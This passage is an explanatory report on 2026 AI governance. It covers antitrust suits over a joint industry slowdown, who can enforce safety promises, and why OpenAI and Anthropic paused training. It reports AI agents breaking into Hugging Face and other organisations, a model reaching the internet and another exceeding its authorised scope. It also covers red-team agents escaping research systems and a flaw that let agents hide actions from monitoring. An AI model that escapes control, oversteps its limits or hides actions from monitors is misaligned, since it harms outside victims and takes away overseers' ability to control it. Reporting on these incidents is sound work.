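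This was the same day that Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his deadline, but the Pentagon's demand concerned how the military could use Claude, not when Anthropic would stop training, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection. The new condition accurately describes what Anthropic is likely to do, but it is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant. Promising to stop only when it is well ahead also gives rivals no reason to make the same promise, whereas promising to stop whatever they do would give them some.

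### Can developers agree to slow down?

The obvious solution is for the developers to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes this risky. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

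The subscribers argue that people who pay for a chatbot get less for their money if its maker agreed with rivals to improve it more slowly. Even small individual losses could add up to a large award, because successful plaintiffs in federal antitrust cases can recover three times what they lost. If, hypothetically, 20 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for six months, they would lose $240 million in total and the developers would owe them $720 million.

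The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They claim that the four companies' talks began months before the essay, and cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition signed by developers' staff.

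The petition is poor evidence of a private deal, because its signatories asked governments to act. In his reply to Amodei, Altman endorsed pacing the frontier and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but he didn't say how much OpenAI would slow down or when. A judge could see the posts of 12 September as four executives expressing the same opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than similar behaviour by competitors to suggest an illegal agreement.

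If the developers did agree, their concern for safety might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for an industry. Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers didn't need to wait for one. A waiver looked unlikely, since Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports.

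Outsiders therefore want incompatible things from the same companies. The subscribers object to a joint slowdown, while the four non-profits that sued in November want a court to stop the developers from building anything more capable. The two sides do agree to some extent about the danger, as the subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He objects to the companies being in charge of the slowdown. A law that slowed every developer would avoid that objection, but until one exists, each developer can cite the antitrust risk as a reason not to coordinate.

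### Who can enforce a promise?

Google dropped its weapons pledge after less than seven years, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o about six months after bringing it back. Nobody outside the companies could stop them. The table compares four kinds of promise by who could enforce them.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Nobody | Outsiders can only criticise |
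| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody in court, though the president promised to appoint an overseer | Officials can apply political pressure |
| Contract clause, such as OpenAI's limits on surveillance by the Pentagon | The two parties | OpenAI can end the contract, but the people under surveillance can't enforce it |
| Statute, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state attorney general | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

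Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at an international summit, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. xAI's was only a draft, and the company later missed its own deadline for finishing it.

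So the leading developers mostly kept the part of the promise that required them to produce a document by a set date. The promise to be open about risks was vaguer, as Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. The promise to stop if risks became intolerable was weaker still, because each company chose its own threshold and could later change it. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do.

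Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The government also buys AI and can investigate the companies, which gives them some reason to keep it satisfied, but only while the president cares about the accord.

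If a company breaks a voluntary promise while telling customers or investors that it is keeping it, they may be able to sue for deception. A company can avoid this by openly changing the promise first, as Anthropic did. It can't change a statute this way, although it can lobby the legislature to weaken the law or Congress to override it.

### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic pause?

The training pauses of 2026 look like the largest concessions any developer has made to people who fear advanced AI. They are also the hardest to attribute to any one cause, because alarming incidents, staff protests and official inquiries happened within weeks of one another.

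| Date in 2026 | Incident or outside pressure | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 11–16 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and reports the attack on the 16th | |
| 20 July | | OpenAI discovers its agents' role and shuts down a service used for training |
| 28 July | Developers' staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests |
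| Early August | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | |
| 18 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI during the month | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | | OpenAI starts the largest run |
| 31 August | | Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training |
| September | California opens an investigation | |
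| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI's training | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | | OpenAI resumes training |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

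OpenAI attributed the August measures to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It blamed the September pause on a configuration error that had let a model reach the internet. It reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That failing would also have been a commercial problem, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's measures followed the break-ins by its own models.

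The timing supports OpenAI's explanation for the July shutdown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down the training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The staff petition and the attorneys general's letter came after the shutdown. Florida's motion likewise came after the September pause.

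The role of outside pressure in OpenAI's August pause is less clear. By then OpenAI had received the attorneys general's letter, and hundreds of its staff had signed the petition. But its framework already called for stronger safeguards during the development of a model with critical capabilities, so OpenAI had reason to slow down even without complaints. Outside pressure may have influenced how much OpenAI told the public about the pause more than it influenced the decision to pause.

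Internal records from before the letters arrived would be the best evidence of what OpenAI intended. Its response to incidents that outsiders hadn't heard about would also help. If it kept training after the other losses of control that it later reported to California, and stopped only once Hugging Face had gone public, publicity was probably important. If it paused after those incidents too, its own alarm would be the better explanation. The same test applies to Anthropic, whose break-ins dated back to April, so it matters when its staff first noticed them. California's lawsuit could reveal some of OpenAI's records.

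Even good records might not fully separate the two causes. A manager who worries about escaped agents probably worries about both the harm they could do and the lawsuits that would follow. If so, outsiders influenced the decision without making a specific demand, because the possibility of legal action made an escape more expensive for the company.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the problems. Anthropic's restrictions on higher-risk training lasted several weeks.

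Some of the new safeguards may last longer than the pauses did. In August OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring flagged suspicious activity, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30. It estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which gives the company a continuing reason to cut back. Outsiders have only a limited ability to tell whether the safeguards work. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
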